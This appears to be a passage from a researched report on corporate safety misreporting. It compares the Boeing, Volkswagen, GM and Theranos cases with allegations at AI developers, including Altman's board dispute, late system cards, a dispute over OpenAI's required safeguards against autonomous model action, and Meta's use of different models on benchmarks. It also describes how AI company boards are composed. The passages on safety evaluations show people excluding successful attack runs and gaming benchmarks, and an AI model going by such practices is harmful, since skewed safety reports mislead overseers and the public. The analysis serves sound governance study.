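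GM's directors seem to have known even less. An anonymous source told the Wall Street Journal that they never received the internal reports on the switch (cited in Huddleston, 2014). Deadline Detroit, summarizing a New York Times investigation, reported that the board rarely discussed vehicle safety beyond periodic reviews of product quality with executives. Independent directors had held at least 80% of the board's seats since 2002. They could hardly have asked about the switch if executives never raised it and it never came up in the board's regular reviews.

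### Theranos and its directors

Theranos claimed it could test for many conditions with a few drops of blood. Its own device could run only some of the tests reliably, and the company quietly ran many others on machines from other manufacturers. It misled investors, patients and the pharmacy chain that offered its tests.

Prosecutors charged Elizabeth Holmes, the founder and chief executive of Theranos, and Ramesh "Sunny" Balwani, its president, in 2018. In January 2022 a jury convicted Holmes on four counts of defrauding investors, acquitted her on four counts concerning patients, and could not agree on three others. Six months later another jury convicted Balwani on every count, including those concerning patients. Holmes was sentenced to just over 11 years in prison and Balwani to 13 (Fortune, 2023). In 2025 an appeals court upheld both convictions and an order to repay $452 million (Duffy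 and Gold, 2026, *Elizabeth Holmes asks President Donald Trump to let her out of prison*). Holmes has also asked the sentencing judge to cut her term by more than two years. She is due to move to a halfway house in 2027 (Faheid, 2026, *ABC: Elizabeth Holmes approved to move to halfway house next year*).

Most of Theranos's directors were outsiders, many of them well-known political and military figures, and few knew much about laboratory testing. Holmes chaired the board and controlled nearly all the votes. James Mattis, a director and retired general, testified at her trial that he had not known how much the company relied on other manufacturers' machines. Another director, the former secretary of state George Shultz, was told by his grandson Tyler, who worked at Theranos, that the company was misusing its quality checks, but he believed Holmes instead.

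### Engineers, managers and chief executives

The criminal cases reached different ranks at each company.

| | Chief executives | Other senior officers | Engineers and middle managers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boeing | No charge | No charge | Chief technical pilot acquitted |
| Volkswagen | Winterkorn charged, trial halted; Audi's chief executive convicted | Head of development convicted | Several convicted |
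| General Motors | No charge | No charge | No charge |
| Theranos | Convicted | President convicted | No charge |

The COSO researchers counted people whom the SEC had named, not people whom courts had convicted, so their figures for accounting fraud can't be compared directly with convictions in these four cases. By their method, the rates are similar. The SEC brought cases against Muilenburg, Winterkorn and Holmes, so it named the chief executive at three of the four companies, compared with 72% in the COSO studies. But four cases are too few to show that safety scandals resemble accounting fraud in this respect. Even if the SEC named the chief executive in only 30% of safety scandals, it would do so in at least three out of four about one time in twelve.

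The two counts probably differ largely because the companies deceived different audiences. The SEC polices statements to investors, many of which chief executives make themselves. Forkner and Schmidt dealt with safety and environmental regulators as part of their jobs, so the false or missing statements led investigators to them. A chief executive might want regulators to believe the same thing without ever writing to them.

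Technical staff seem to take part in safety misreporting more often than in accounting fraud, where the SEC named lower-level employees in 23% of cases. Someone has to write the software that detects an emissions test, and the German court convicted the people in charge of that work after years of hearing evidence. But at Theranos, technical staff were more useful to prosecutors as witnesses than as defendants. The former laboratory director testified that he had raised doubts about the tests with his superiors before he left.

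The shortage of convicted chief executives is weak evidence that they were innocent. Geography explains part of the shortage. Liang lived in California, and American agents arrested Schmidt while he was on vacation in Florida. Winterkorn stayed in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States.

Prosecutors can also prove intent more easily against the person who wrote an incriminating message than against a superior who set an impossible deadline, although Forkner's acquittal suggests that even such a message may not be enough. At GM, knowledge was so scattered that prosecutors might have struggled to find one person who knew the whole story. Companies also supply much of the evidence. GM's board received its account of the top executives' conduct from a lawyer whom Barra and the board had hired, and companies usually prefer findings that place the fault with less senior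 employees.

The tester and the safety lead at the hypothetical AI developer that threw out four successful attacks would be in Forkner's position, because their names would be on the logs and on any correspondence with a regulator. If the chief executive had only asked whether the four runs were "fair", there might be no document connecting that question to the published 22%.

### Boards and safety records

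None of these boards consisted mainly of top executives, so removing inside directors would not have prevented the scandals. But these cases can't show whether board independence affects safety, because companies with similar boards and no scandal don't make the news. Testing that requires a comparison group, which several researchers have found.

Kassinis and Vafeas (2002), in *Corporate boards and outside stakeholders as determinants of environmental litigation*, compared 209 companies that had been sued under environmental laws between 1994 and 1998 with matched companies that had not. Companies were more likely to be sued if they had larger boards, more directors from industrial firms or more shares held by insiders, and less likely if their outside directors held more seats on other boards. The result for insiders concerns their shareholdings rather than their board seats, so it bears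 only loosely on board independence. Matching also can't rule out that companies in more polluting businesses recruit more directors from industrial firms.

The stock exchange rules that followed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act allow a better test. Lixiong Guo and Zhiyan Wang describe such a test in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Board Independence Can Affect Employee Safety and Health* (2024). They used a method called difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change at the companies that already complied from the change at those that had to act. Suppose injuries per 100 workers fall from 6.0 to 5.0 at the companies that had to change and from 5.0 to 4.45 at the others. The estimated effect of the rule is

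(5.0 − 6.0) − (4.45 − 5.0) = −0.45,

or 9% of an average rate of five. Guo and Wang did find a fall of 9% relative to the average, and the chance that a workplace broke federal safety standards fell by 17%. The affected companies also spent more on safety and more often tied the chief executive's pay to it. The improvement was concentrated at companies with many long-term, employee-friendly investors, which suggests that independent directors protected workers mainly when large shareholders wanted them to.

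*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety* examined the same reform and found the opposite. Injuries rose at companies whose boards became independent, and those companies became less likely to tie executives' pay to safety. The two studies disagree about both what the new directors did and how injuries changed.

Misreporting might explain some of the disagreement between the two studies about injuries. American injury rates come largely from employers' own logs, so a stricter board could raise the recorded rate just by making managers write down every accident. Inspectors, not employers, record violations of safety standards, which makes Guo and Wang's 17% the more convincing of their two figures. But better record-keeping would not explain why one study found more safety-related pay and the other found less.

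Malm and Mobbs (2016), in *Independent Directors and Corporate Litigation*, offer another explanation, that the effect depends on the company. They sorted lawsuits against large American companies into 14 categories and used the same rules to test the effect of independence. Companies that had to add independent directors later faced fewer lawsuits of many kinds. But at those where company-specific knowledge mattered most, lawsuits over defective products and lawsuits by employees became more likely. They suggest that outsiders struggle to monitor what happens inside such companies, and give GM as an example. This matches Duchin and colleagues' finding that outside directors improved performance only where they could easily learn about the company. However, lawsuits are a rough measure of safety, because a company that hides a defect well may not be sued over it for years.

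Delay in announcing a known defect is the outcome closest to misreporting. Wowak, Ball and colleagues (2021), in *The Influence of Female Directors on Product Recall Decisions*, measured this delay in 4,271 recalls by 92 medical-product companies between 2002 and 2013. They counted the days between a company first learning of a defect and recalling the product. They compared each company with itself as its board changed, which removes fixed differences between companies, such as a cautious founder. When the share of women on the board rose by one standard deviation, companies recalled their most dangerous products 16 days sooner, according to a summary by the Harvard Kennedy School. The effect appeared only on boards with at least two women.

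The same increase came with 30% more recalls for minor defects, or about three more per company over the 12 years, which implies a base of only about ten. More recalls could mean more openness or more defects, though the researchers adjusted for each company's recall history. They also adjusted for board independence, so their result concerns who the directors were rather than whether they had ties to management. A company that was already becoming more careful might have both appointed women and sped up its recalls. The researchers ran further checks for this, but they could not rule it out because directors were not assigned to companies at random.

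Neville, Byron and colleagues pooled earlier studies and found that misconduct of all kinds is somewhat less common at companies with more independent boards. The link was strongest for independent audit committees, according to Lehigh University's *First Global Meta-Analysis of Board Independence*. It is much less clear why boards would affect safety. In *Boards of directors' influences on occupational health and safety*, Ebbevi, Von Thiele Schwarz and colleagues (2021) reviewed the literature and found no research on the basic mechanics of that influence. The evidence modestly favors independent directors, but least at companies that outsiders find hard to understand, which probably include AI developers.

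### What AI developers lack

Wowak and colleagues could measure recall delays because the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts recalls into three classes of severity and keeps records of them. No comparable record exists for AI models. Developers decide how severe most of their own incidents are, so a researcher who counted disclosures could not tell whether a company that disclosed many incidents was more dangerous or more candid.

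The FAA certifies an aircraft before it enters service, but American regulators do not certify an AI model before its release. Certification did not stop Boeing from misleading the FAA. In 2025 the agency proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, partly for interfering with the independence of safety officials, Reuters reported. But certification requires a company to make specific statements to officials who rely on them, which gave prosecutors a definite falsehood to charge. It would be much harder to base a charge on a vague sentence in a system card.

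Outsiders can also test a car without the maker's help. Researchers exposed Volkswagen by fitting portable instruments to ordinary diesel cars and driving them on American roads. Anyone can question a released AI model, but they may learn little about the version the company tested. The developer may have added safeguards or changed the model without changing its name. If an outsider using the model broke into the hypothetical company's practice network less than 30% of the time, they could not tell whether the original figure had been wrong or the safeguards were working.

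After a crash, investigators can demand the wreckage, the flight recorder and the company's papers, and injured people can sue. The GM defect came to light largely through a lawsuit by the parents of a woman who died in one of the cars. Their expert took switches apart and found that GM had changed the switch without changing its part number. A dangerous AI model may cause no visible accident, and if it helps someone commit a crime, the victims may never learn that a model was involved.

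## What is known about misreporting at AI developers

The best-documented accusations of safety misreporting at an AI developer concern what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told directors and colleagues in 2022 and 2023. Testifying under oath in May 2026, several former colleagues accused him of dishonesty. Altman denied trying to deceive the board, and the court never decided who was right. At other developers, the known cases mostly involve late documents and disputes over what a safety framework required.

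### What OpenAI's directors say Altman told them

In November 2023 the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Three of the board's six members worked for the company: Altman, president Greg Brockman and chief scientist Ilya Sutskever. Sutskever and the three outside directors, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, voted to remove Altman. Staff threatened to leave en masse, and Altman returned within days. Fortune (2024) reported that D'Angelo was the only one of the four who had voted him out to keep his seat.

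The accusation that best fits the definition of misreporting concerns events in the winter of 2022. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of a book excerpt by the Wall Street Journal reporter Keach Hagey, reports that Altman told the board that a joint safety committee with Microsoft had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that the committee had approved only one. If this is right, a chief executive gave his board false information about a safeguard, and the truth might well have changed what the directors did next. Hagey relied on insiders' accounts, so this remains an allegation.

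Toner made a broader version of the charge in a 2024 podcast, saying Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes "on multiple occasions", according to Silicon UK. She also said the directors had learned on Twitter of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. Shivon Zilis, another former director, testified in 2026 that the board "voiced extreme concern" about releasing ChatGPT without telling it, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Zilis works for a company owned by Elon Musk, who was suing OpenAI, and she is the mother of four of his children. Her testimony alone would be weak evidence, but it agrees with Toner's account.

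Failing to mention a launch is different from making a false statement about it, but it would count as misreporting if officers had left ChatGPT out of a board briefing on coming releases. OpenAI had already offered developers similar models for months, so its officers may not have thought of ChatGPT as a major release.

At the trial, Toner and McCauley spoke more about their loss of trust than about particular statements. Toner said there was "no one single cause" for Altman's dismissal, and described a pattern that concerned his honesty and resistance to oversight. According to Piedmont Exedra, McCauley said the directors had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us" and were hearing that others at the company were copying the dishonest behavior. This testimony is strong evidence that the directors distrusted Altman, but much weaker evidence that any one statement was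 false.

Sutskever supplied much of the material behind the dismissal. He testified that he spent about a year gathering evidence of a "consistent pattern of lying" and put it in a document at the board's request. The document ran to 52 pages (Reuters, *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, 2026). In an earlier deposition, he said that many of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, then the technology chief, and that some of his claims relied on second-hand knowledge. Where he was repeating what Murati told him, his account does not independently corroborate hers.

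A handful of people supplied most of the accusations, though a reader who finds them in a book, a magazine, a watchdog's report and a court transcript may think that many people made them separately. The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation used Sutskever's memos and notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Its reporters described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). A 2025 report called the "OpenAI Files" also relied on concerns that journalists had traced to Murati and Sutskever, according to Fortune (2025).

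Those people also have interests of their own. Murati, Sutskever and Amodei all lead companies that compete with OpenAI, and Toner and McCauley lost their seats in the dispute. Sutskever's motives are mixed. He told the court that he held a stake in OpenAI worth about $7 billion, so testimony that damaged the company could have cost him a great deal of money.

### Murati's account of a safety review

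Murati gave the most specific sworn account. She testified that Altman told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model did not need to go through the deployment safety board, an internal group that reviewed models before release. She then asked Jason Kwon, the general counsel, and found that his account and Altman's "were not the same thing" (Shopifreaks, *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati testifies under oath*, 2026). When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026).

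This is better evidence than the directors' general distrust. Murati took part in both conversations, described them under penalty of perjury, and named someone who could contradict her. But two people can give different accounts without either lying. Altman might have taken a lawyer's passing remark for a decision, or heard something from a different lawyer. Messages written at the time would be better evidence of what happened than Murati's opinion of his honesty.

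Even if Altman lied to Murati, the lie would not meet the definition of safety-relevant misreporting, because he told it to a fellow officer and not to the board, a regulator or the public. It would have led to misreporting if Murati had believed him, the model had skipped the review and the company had then told its directors that every model had passed, but she checked what he told her. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, contended that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review, according to Piedmont Exedra, but the court never ruled on that claim.

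David Schizer, an expert witness for Musk, said that a board could not accept the conduct Molo described, even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer is a former dean of Columbia Law School and charged $1,500 an hour. Molo asked him to assume the facts, so his testimony is evidence only of how serious the conduct would be if it happened.

Murati accused Altman more broadly of "saying one thing to one person and completely the opposite to another". Yet she wanted him to stay as chief executive, and pressed the directors for a fuller justification of his removal, because she feared the company would fall apart. Sutskever also backed Altman's return, and told the court he had done so to keep the company from being destroyed. Supporting Altman did not amount to withdrawing their accusations, since someone can believe both that a chief executive lies and that the company would collapse without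 him. Their behavior does suggest that a board acting against a chief executive may not have the support of the officers who supplied the evidence.

### Altman's denial and the WilmerHale review

Altman told the court that he disagreed with testimony that depicted him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). He also said, "I was not trying to deceive the board" (Wang, 2026, *Musk v. Altman live updates*). Altman said there had been "misunderstandings", criticized how the directors had handled his removal and said he was unaware of some of the accusations.

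Altman's denial concerns his intentions, so some of his statements could still have been wrong. If he sincerely believed that the committee had approved all three GPT-4 enhancements, he did not lie to the board. He might still have been at fault if he could easily have checked before assuring the board. If someone he had good reason to trust told him that all three had been approved, he made an honest error.

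Soon after Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to examine the dispute. The firm interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, it found that trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, that the directors had acted within their broad discretion when they dismissed him, and that his conduct did not require dismissal. According to the summary, the directors also acted too hastily, without a full inquiry and without giving Altman a chance to respond. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI later stressed another finding, that the dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security".

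WilmerHale's published findings are the strongest evidence in Altman's favor, because the firm saw far more of the company's records than any journalist had. They also contradict a common account that the board removed Altman because it thought a particular model was dangerous. But the findings cover only why the directors removed him and whether they had to, not whether he told them that the committee had approved three enhancements, or whether the committee had in fact approved them. Toner complained that Altman gave the directors inaccurate information, which could be true even if every OpenAI product was safe.

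Outsiders can't check how WilmerHale weighed the evidence. The New Yorker found that its investigation produced no written report, according to Tech Brew. The company's own board commissioned the inquiry, as at General Motors, and in both cases the investigator cleared the chief executive of the most serious suspicion. But the two directors who oversaw the WilmerHale review, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, were new to the board, and the directors who had dismissed Altman had agreed to their appointment.

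In The Economist in May 2024, Taylor and Summers rejected Toner and McCauley's claims about Altman and wrote that they had found him highly forthcoming in nearly six months of almost daily contact. Their account is first-hand and deserves the same weight as that of the directors who distrusted him, but it covers a different period. A chief executive who has just lost his job over his candor has a strong reason to be open with the next board, whether or not he was open with the last one.

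### What the verdict decided

Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and now owns a competitor, xAI, accused Altman, Brockman and the company of betraying its charitable purpose. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony, a nine-person advisory jury took less than two hours to find that he had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding the same day, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

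The jury did not rule on the merits (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reports that jurors also never reached the questions of whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach and whether Musk's own efforts to hire OpenAI's staff should count against him. The judge had warned the lawyers at the start that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

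The jurors could reach their verdict without deciding whether to believe Murati or Altman about misreporting. The law allowed three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, and Musk filed in 2024. The cut-off dates for his three claims were August 2021, August 2022 and November 2021, according to International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026). Jurors found that any harm to Musk had come before those dates. Altman's alleged statement about GPT-4 came in the winter of 2022, after all three dates.

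Both sides made claims that the verdict does not support. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, said the finding confirmed that the lawsuit was a "hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor". Musk said there was no question that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves, and announced an appeal, according to The Free Press Journal's *The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits*. The trial mattered for the study of misreporting because it produced sworn testimony about matters previously known from leaks and interviews, including Altman's answers under cross-examination.

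### Missing and late system cards

Disputes at other developers more often concern documents not published on time. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published the first model card for it (Google's name for a system card) about three weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking international safety commitments it had made in 2024. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments and that the model had undergone rigorous safety checks. It had earlier said it considered the March version an experiment.

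The delay in publishing the model card was not itself misreporting, because a missing card contains no false statement. Google's claim to be meeting its commitments could be false only if an experimental version open to the public counts as a release, and reasonable people could disagree about that. Either way, the practical harm was that people used the model for three weeks without published results that might have helped them judge its risks.

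xAI took longer. It released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card, which researchers at rival developers criticized publicly, and published one about six weeks later. One of its advisers said that the company had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. xAI had also missed its own May deadline for a finished safety framework, which it published in August. Missing a deadline breaks a promise, but the company would have misreported only if it had claimed to have met it, or if it had never run the tests it said it had.

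OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1, which it released to developers in April 2025. It said it would not publish one because the model was not at the frontier. Critics could dispute that judgment, but the company did not hide the omission.

### Disputes over what a framework required

In February 2026 a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating California's new safety law, which bars large developers from making false statements about compliance with their own safety frameworks. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model whose hacking ability it was treating as "high". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore required safeguards to stop the model from acting on its own against the company's wishes, and that OpenAI had not put them in place.

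OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous. It read the framework as requiring those safeguards only if a model could also work on its own for long periods, and the company had no firm evidence that this one could. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

Whether OpenAI broke its framework is a separate question from whether it misled anyone. Suppose a framework requires a safeguard for any model with a certain ability, but the company decides that the safeguard is needed only if the model also has a second ability. If it releases a model with only the first ability, without the safeguard, and explains this in the system card, readers know what it did, even if it broke its promise. If the card says only that the release "complied with the framework", a reader who takes the rule at face value will wrongly believe that the safeguard is in place. OpenAI explained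 its reading in the system card, so the charge of misreporting is weaker than the charge of non-compliance.

In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that it had completed one set of evaluations three days later than its policy required, and had fallen short of the policy in a few other ways. Admitting non-compliance is close to the opposite of misreporting. Counting such admissions against a company would reward companies that look less carefully for lapses or don't disclose them.

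In July 2023 OpenAI pledged to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to research on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. Unnamed sources told Fortune in 2024 that the team doing this research never received anything close to that share. OpenAI disbanded the team that year. Even if the sources were right, OpenAI misreported only if it never meant to keep the pledge or continued to cite it after deciding not to keep it.

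### Incidents that the public learned of late

The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. Executives told the staff and the board in April 2023. They did not tell the public or the FBI, because the hacker had taken no customer data and they believed he was a private individual with no link to a foreign government. On this account, the board received the information it needed. Not telling the public would be misreporting only if OpenAI had made a statement about its security that the break-in made untrue.

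The same test applies to the six incidents that OpenAI disclosed together in September 2026.

Microsoft provides the clearest example of a false statement about a safeguard. In June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, containing an unreleased version of GPT-4, without approval from its joint safety board with OpenAI. A Microsoft spokesman denied that the tests had used GPT-4. After the article appeared, the company said it had investigated further and found that some small tests had used an early version of the model without the safety board reviewing them first.

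Microsoft itself corrected the record, so there are no conflicting accounts to weigh. It is still unclear whether anyone was at fault and who inside Microsoft supplied the wrong answer. The spokesman may have repeated in good faith what colleagues told him. But the company found the truth soon after publication, which suggests that it could have found it before issuing the denial. That would make the denial careless misreporting, which is much less serious than a lie.

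According to Hagey's book, nobody had told OpenAI's board about the India tests either, and an outside director heard of them from an employee in a hallway. The directors learned of several of these problems in similar ways. Toner found out about the GPT-4 approvals herself, and Sutskever, who worked at the company and sat on the board, brought his concerns to the outside directors. An inside director was one of the board's best sources of information against the chief executive, which supports the case for keeping at least one well-informed insider on the board who is willing to speak up.

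### Founders prosecuted for false claims about AI products

American prosecutors have charged several founders with lying about AI. The alleged lies were told mainly to investors and were about what a product could do or how well it sold, not about safety.

In April 2025 prosecutors in New York charged Albert Saniger, the founder and former chief executive of the shopping app Nate, with defrauding investors who had put in more than $40 million. He had told them that AI completed customers' purchases. Prosecutors allege that the app's automation rate was effectively zero and that contractors in the Philippines made the purchases by hand. In 2024 New York prosecutors charged Ilit Raz, the founder of the recruitment company Joonko, with lying to investors about its customers and revenue. The SEC also accused her of making false claims about Joonko's use of AI.

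Paul Roberts, the founder and chief executive of the advertising company Kubient, pleaded guilty to securities fraud in 2024 and was sentenced to a year and a day in prison. Kubient had reported $1.3 million of revenue for using its AI tool to test clients' data for fraud, but had not carried out the tests. The SEC also accused the finance chief and the chair of the audit committee of learning about the problem and misleading the auditors. Audit committee members are rarely accused in such cases, and the COSO researchers found them named in only 2% of accounting fraud cases.

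The Kubient case is the closest to a false safety report because it involved invented test results. It probably ended in a conviction because the false tests also produced false revenue, which auditors and the SEC know how to trace. A developer could invent safety test results without affecting its accounts.

Another example, at Meta, has not led to a prosecution. In April 2025 the company promoted its Llama 4 models with a high score on a public leaderboard, but the version it had entered differed from the one it released. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the team had "fudged" the results "a little bit" by using different models for different tests. This case, too, concerned capability, but choosing which model to test in the same way could make a dangerous system look safe.

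### What so few cases can show about roles

Chief executives are accused most often, but the record is too small and selective to show that they are usually responsible. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that chief executives take part in 72% of safety misreporting, the rate in the COSO studies of accounting fraud, or in 30%. If a randomly chosen case involved a chief executive, this person should consider the higher figure 2.4 times as likely as the lower one (72 ÷ 30), which would raise their confidence in it from 50% to about 71%.

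The OpenAI case became public because a board dismissed its chief executive and a rich co-founder later sued him, so it is not a random sample. If only cases about chief executives attract that much attention, the best-known case would involve a chief executive whichever figure was true, and the person's confidence should stay at 50%. The other accusations against Altman would change little, because they concern the same man and come largely from the same witnesses.

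The founder prosecutions have a similar bias. A start-up's founder usually makes the pitch to investors, so a false pitch is easy to trace to the founder, whereas a false line in a large developer's system card could come from any of dozens of people.

Testers and safety leads hardly appear in the record. They may rarely misreport, or people outside the companies may be unable to see the logs, in which case a tester who wrongly excluded four successful attacks would leave no public trace. The table therefore shows whom people have accused and how well they have supported the accusations, rather than how often each group misreports. Entries marked "capability" do not concern safety.

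| Role | Allegation | Sworn testimony | Admission | Official finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | OpenAI: told the board that a committee had approved three GPT-4 enhancements. Nate and Joonko: misled investors (capability) | OpenAI: gave the technology chief a false account of legal advice on a safety review, which falls outside the definition | None | Kubient: convicted after a guilty plea (capability) |
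| Finance chief or audit committee chair | Kubient: misled the auditors (capability) | None | None | None |
| Researchers and testers | None | None | Meta: chose different models for different Llama 4 tests, by a former chief scientist's account (capability) | None |
| Company, with no individual identified as responsible | OpenAI: released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards its framework required, which is disputed and may not be misreporting | None | Microsoft: wrongly denied testing GPT-4 in India | None |

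## How the boards of AI developers are composed

OpenAI's directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman in 2023, but three of the four who voted to do so soon lost their seats. Directors are more likely to challenge a chief executive if the chief executive's allies can't easily replace them. At Anthropic, SpaceX, Meta and Alphabet, founders hold most of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters. At OpenAI, a nonprofit foundation chooses the directors, but most of the foundation's directors probably also sit on the company's board.

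Two of these companies first sold shares to the public in 2026. SpaceX, which owns xAI, raised $75 billion in June, and the total rose to $85.7 billion after its banks used an option to sell more shares, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. Such a sale closes when the buyers have paid and received their shares, normally a day or two later.

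OpenAI filed confidentially for a public offering in June, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic’s IPO Reality Check*. It then delayed its plans and sought private funding, according to Nairametrics' *Anthropic files for IPO, plans Nasdaq listing under ticker ANT* (2026). Unlike listed companies, OpenAI does not yet have to tell shareholders which directors it considers independent or disclose large dealings with them.

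### Few insiders, many business ties

Executives hold few seats on most of these boards. At the end of 2025, OpenAI's company board had seven members, and Altman was the only executive. Two bankers joined in July 2026, so the board has nine members if nobody else has joined or left. Mark Zuckerberg was the only executive on Meta's board of about 15 in 2025. Alphabet's shareholders elected ten directors that year, including the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and the founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and its president, his sister Daniela, hold two of the company's seven board seats. Elon Musk is SpaceX's chief executive, technology chief and chairman. Before the listing, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, and several investors also sat on the board.

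Insiders hold about 7% of the seats at Meta, 11% at OpenAI, 29% at Anthropic and 30% at Alphabet. In the COSO study of frauds from 1998 to 2007, insiders held an average of 30% of the seats at fraud companies and 25% at similar companies with no alleged fraud. The share of insiders is a poor guide to who controls a company. Meta has the smallest share of the four, but Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes and can replace every other director.

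Affiliated directors are harder to count because the number depends on the rule used to define independence. Under Nasdaq's rule, a director who runs one of the company's customers can count as independent if that customer's payments stay below 5% of the company's revenue for the year. The Tech Portal reports that Anthropic's revenue was $33.24 billion for the first nine months of 2026. Applying the 5% limit to that figure, the chief executive of a customer that spent $1.6 billion with Anthropic over those months could sit on its board as an independent director.

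At least four of OpenAI's eight outside directors are affiliated under the broader definition, which includes any business tie. The chairman, Bret Taylor, runs a start-up that builds on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo's company Quora sells access to them. The two bankers who joined in 2026 run companies that use OpenAI's technology. These ties may all be too small to influence anyone, but a customer's chief executive may have more reason to want a new model soon than another month of testing.

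Meta and Alphabet have also had directors with business or financial ties to the company. Meta's board in 2025 included Hock Tan, the chief executive of Broadcom, which helps Meta design its AI chips. Two of Alphabet's outside directors, John Doerr and Ram Shriram, were early investors in Google.

Alphabet is unusual because its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not found the company. Five of its seven outside directors in 2025 had joined before he became chief executive at the end of 2019, so they do not owe him their seats. At OpenAI, Adam D'Angelo is the only outside director who joined before Sam Altman became chief executive.

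### OpenAI's foundation and its safety committee

In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors may weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns only 26% of the company but can appoint and remove every company director under an agreement with California's attorney general. The company's board can dismiss Altman, and if it refuses, the Foundation can replace the board.

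This check is weaker than it looks, because the same people sit on both boards. At the end of 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, seven of whom also sat on the company's board. David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the custody bank BNY have since joined both boards, and Taylor chairs both (Dina, 2026, *OpenAI adds two banking CEOs to its board as an IPO looms*). Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined only the Foundation's board in September 2026. If there have been no other changes, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the company's board. The Foundation's board would need a majority of six to oppose the company's board, and at least four of those votes would have to come from directors who sit on both.

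Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, told Stokel-Walker that the agreement protects the public better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants. But she said directors who serve on both boards would find it "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The Safety and Security Committee belongs to the Foundation, not the company. Under the agreement, it can order changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets OpenAI's safety thresholds. In a case like the hypothetical company's "22%, below threshold", the committee could therefore stop the release if the directors doubted the decision to exclude the four runs.

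Altman still makes the ordinary release decisions. The committee can veto them, but only if it learns of a problem in time.

The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, sits only on the Foundation's board. Christiano also serves on the committee and attends the company board's meetings as a non-voting observer, so he can compare what management tells the company's directors with what it tells the committee. In 2024 OpenAI also named the retired general Paul Nakasone, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and D'Angelo to the committee. If all three still serve, most of the committee also sits on the company's board.

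Christiano has the expertise to ask about excluded runs. He led research at OpenAI on making language models follow human intentions, and left in 2021. That is long enough ago to satisfy the stock exchanges' three-year rule, although he may still have friends at the company. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that AI companies, including OpenAI, were not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that outsiders should judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Having said this publicly, he would probably find it harder to stay quiet about a misleading report.

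The bankers' experience should help the board catch errors in the accounts, but probably not errors in a safety test. Vince is to chair the audit committee, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Expands Board With Fintech, Banking Leaders Ahead Of Potential IPO*.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation. Its stated purpose, quoted in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), is "to responsibly develop and maintain advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity". Anthropic explains in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* that this legal form allows directors to serve the public interest but does not make them answerable to the public. The company therefore created the Long-Term Benefit Trust, designed to have five trustees with no financial stake in Anthropic. The trust can elect and remove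 four of the company's seven directors.

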